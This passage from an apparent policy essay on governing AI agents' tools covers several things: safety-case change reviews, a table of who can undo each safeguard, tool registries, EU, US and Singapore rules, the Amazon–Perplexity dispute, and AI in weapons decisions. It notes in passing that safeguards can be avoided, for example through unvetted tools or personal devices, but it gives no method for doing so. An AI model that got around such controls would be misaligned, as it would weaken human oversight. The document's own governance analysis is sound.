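Few existing safety cases provide a way to detect such events. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. They acknowledge that expanded tool access invalidates old evidence, and their template requires each safety case to list the changes that require a new review. To enforce this in software, the harness could record a fingerprint of an agent's tools, logins and settings when reviewers approve it, and later block anything that doesn't match. The agent could keep using the approved version while reviewers considered the new one. This would work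 poorly for tools hosted on someone else's server.

### Who can undo each safeguard?

A safety case restrains only people who have agreed to follow it or who can be forced to. Other institutions can keep abilities out of agents or discourage people from restoring those abilities, but each affects different people.

| Instrument | Whom or what it binds | Who can undo or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | An agent, until somebody grants access | Whoever controls the setting, often the user |
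| Reviewed and signed registry | Tools offered through that registry | Its operator, or a user who installs tools from elsewhere |
| List set by an employer | Work accounts and computers | The administrator, or staff who use their own devices |
| Incident reporting | Companies the law covers | Lawmakers, or a company that conceals an incident |
| Liability | Anyone a court can hold responsible | Lawmakers, or a defendant who can't pay or can't be found |
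| Public monitoring of tools | Nobody | Developers who keep their tools private |

An employer's tool list is probably the most useful of these for ordinary office agents. Employees can't approve a forbidden tool themselves, so they aren't tempted to click "always allow". The employer also controls the logins, so it can block a tool's access to a resource if staff get around the list. But employees may still paste company data into a personal agent that the list doesn't cover.

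A registry's signature proves who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but a criminal can sign a malicious tool too. Review adds protection, but several registries that claimed to run security checks still carried malicious skills. A signature is more useful after a tool has been approved, because it lets a harness detect later changes.

Incident reporting and liability apply only after something has gone wrong. EPA's preference for concentrating on plants that have had accidents has the same limitation. Waiting for accidents may be reasonable when harms are frequent and modest, such as an agent deleting files, because each case teaches companies what to restrict. It is a poor way to deal with a disaster that society can't let happen even once. Liability still gives companies a reason to withhold tools before an accident if they expect a court to blame them. But when an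 agent combines one company's model, another's harness and a stranger's tool, each may hope the court will blame somebody else.

Regulators can use monitoring like Stein's for the AI Security Institute to see that the number of payment tools is growing before the first large theft, which gives them time to use one of the other instruments. The monitoring itself doesn't directly restrain anyone.

### What current rules say about tools

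Most official texts that deal directly with agents' tools are advice. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026 and revised in May, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued guidance on agents in May 2026. Ignoring either text breaks no law. Such advice can still become binding if a customer writes it into a contract, and a court might consult it when deciding whether a company was careless.

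The European Union's AI Act is binding and contains something close to management of change. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a customer or another company makes the change, it takes on the provider's duties. The definition doesn't mention tools, but giving a high-risk system an unplanned ability to act on its own recommendations could well qualify. A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for many tools from the start, although the original assessment then has to cover them. Most office assistants fall outside the high-risk category, so this part of the Act would not stop their users from adding a tool that sends email.

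American state laws mainly regulate the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that from January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties could expose a developer that promises to withhold a tool and then supplies it. But they don't require developers to withhold any particular tool, and they don't apply to a small company that connects a downloaded model to a bank account.

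### Rules that require openness

Some laws make such limits harder to keep. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to let competitors' products work with their operating systems and virtual assistants. If Apple's own services can use a feature of the iPhone, Apple generally has to offer the same feature to others. Apple has argued that this exposes private data to companies that may handle it badly. Supporters of the law reply that a platform's owner can use security as an excuse to keep out rivals, and that customers should be able to choose an assistant the owner didn't make.

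Both concerns are reasonable, and the Act tries to accommodate them by allowing measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the operating system. Because the duty concerns equal access, a company doesn't have to offer rivals a feature that its own services lack. If it considers an ability too dangerous for any assistant, it can withhold the ability from all of them. Withholding it from rivals' assistants as unsafe is harder to justify if the company's own assistant keeps it.

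Similar disputes arise over agents' access to websites. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent and entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor.

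Amazon's position would help anyone who wants to place limits at the resource, because a shop can't apply special rules to agents it can't recognise. But a right to exclude agents would also let a shop admit only its own, regardless of how safe they are. A fairer compromise might require agents to identify themselves. Shops would have to publish their conditions for admission, such as a spending cap, and apply them to their own agents too. A bank or hospital would need more freedom to refuse agents than a bookshop would, since a mistaken book purchase is usually easy to return.

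### Weapons

Weapons are the hardest test of these institutions, because the harm could be enormous and a government owns the actuator. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which amounts to withholding one actuator from AI. Because this was a political statement with no treaty or inspections behind it, either country could abandon it without the other knowing.

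The pledge also allows AI a large role in the steps before the final decision. A system that can't launch anything might still analyse radar data and report incoming missiles to a commander. The commander would then have only minutes to check the oracle's answer before acting on it. In the false alarm of 1980, people avoided disaster by consulting other sources, so keeping such sources independent of the AI may matter as much as keeping a person in charge of the launch.

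Anthropic tried to set limits as a supplier by seeking assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

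The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The argument has some merit, because an army can't easily depend on a product that its supplier might alter during an operation. One can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But a supplier may know better than its customer how unreliable a model is, and a government that punishes companies for asking for limits will probably hear fewer warnings. Even if Anthropic wins, its terms cover only Claude, so the military could connect another company's model, or an open-weight one, to the same weapons.

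A lasting limit would therefore have to bind the armed forces themselves. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
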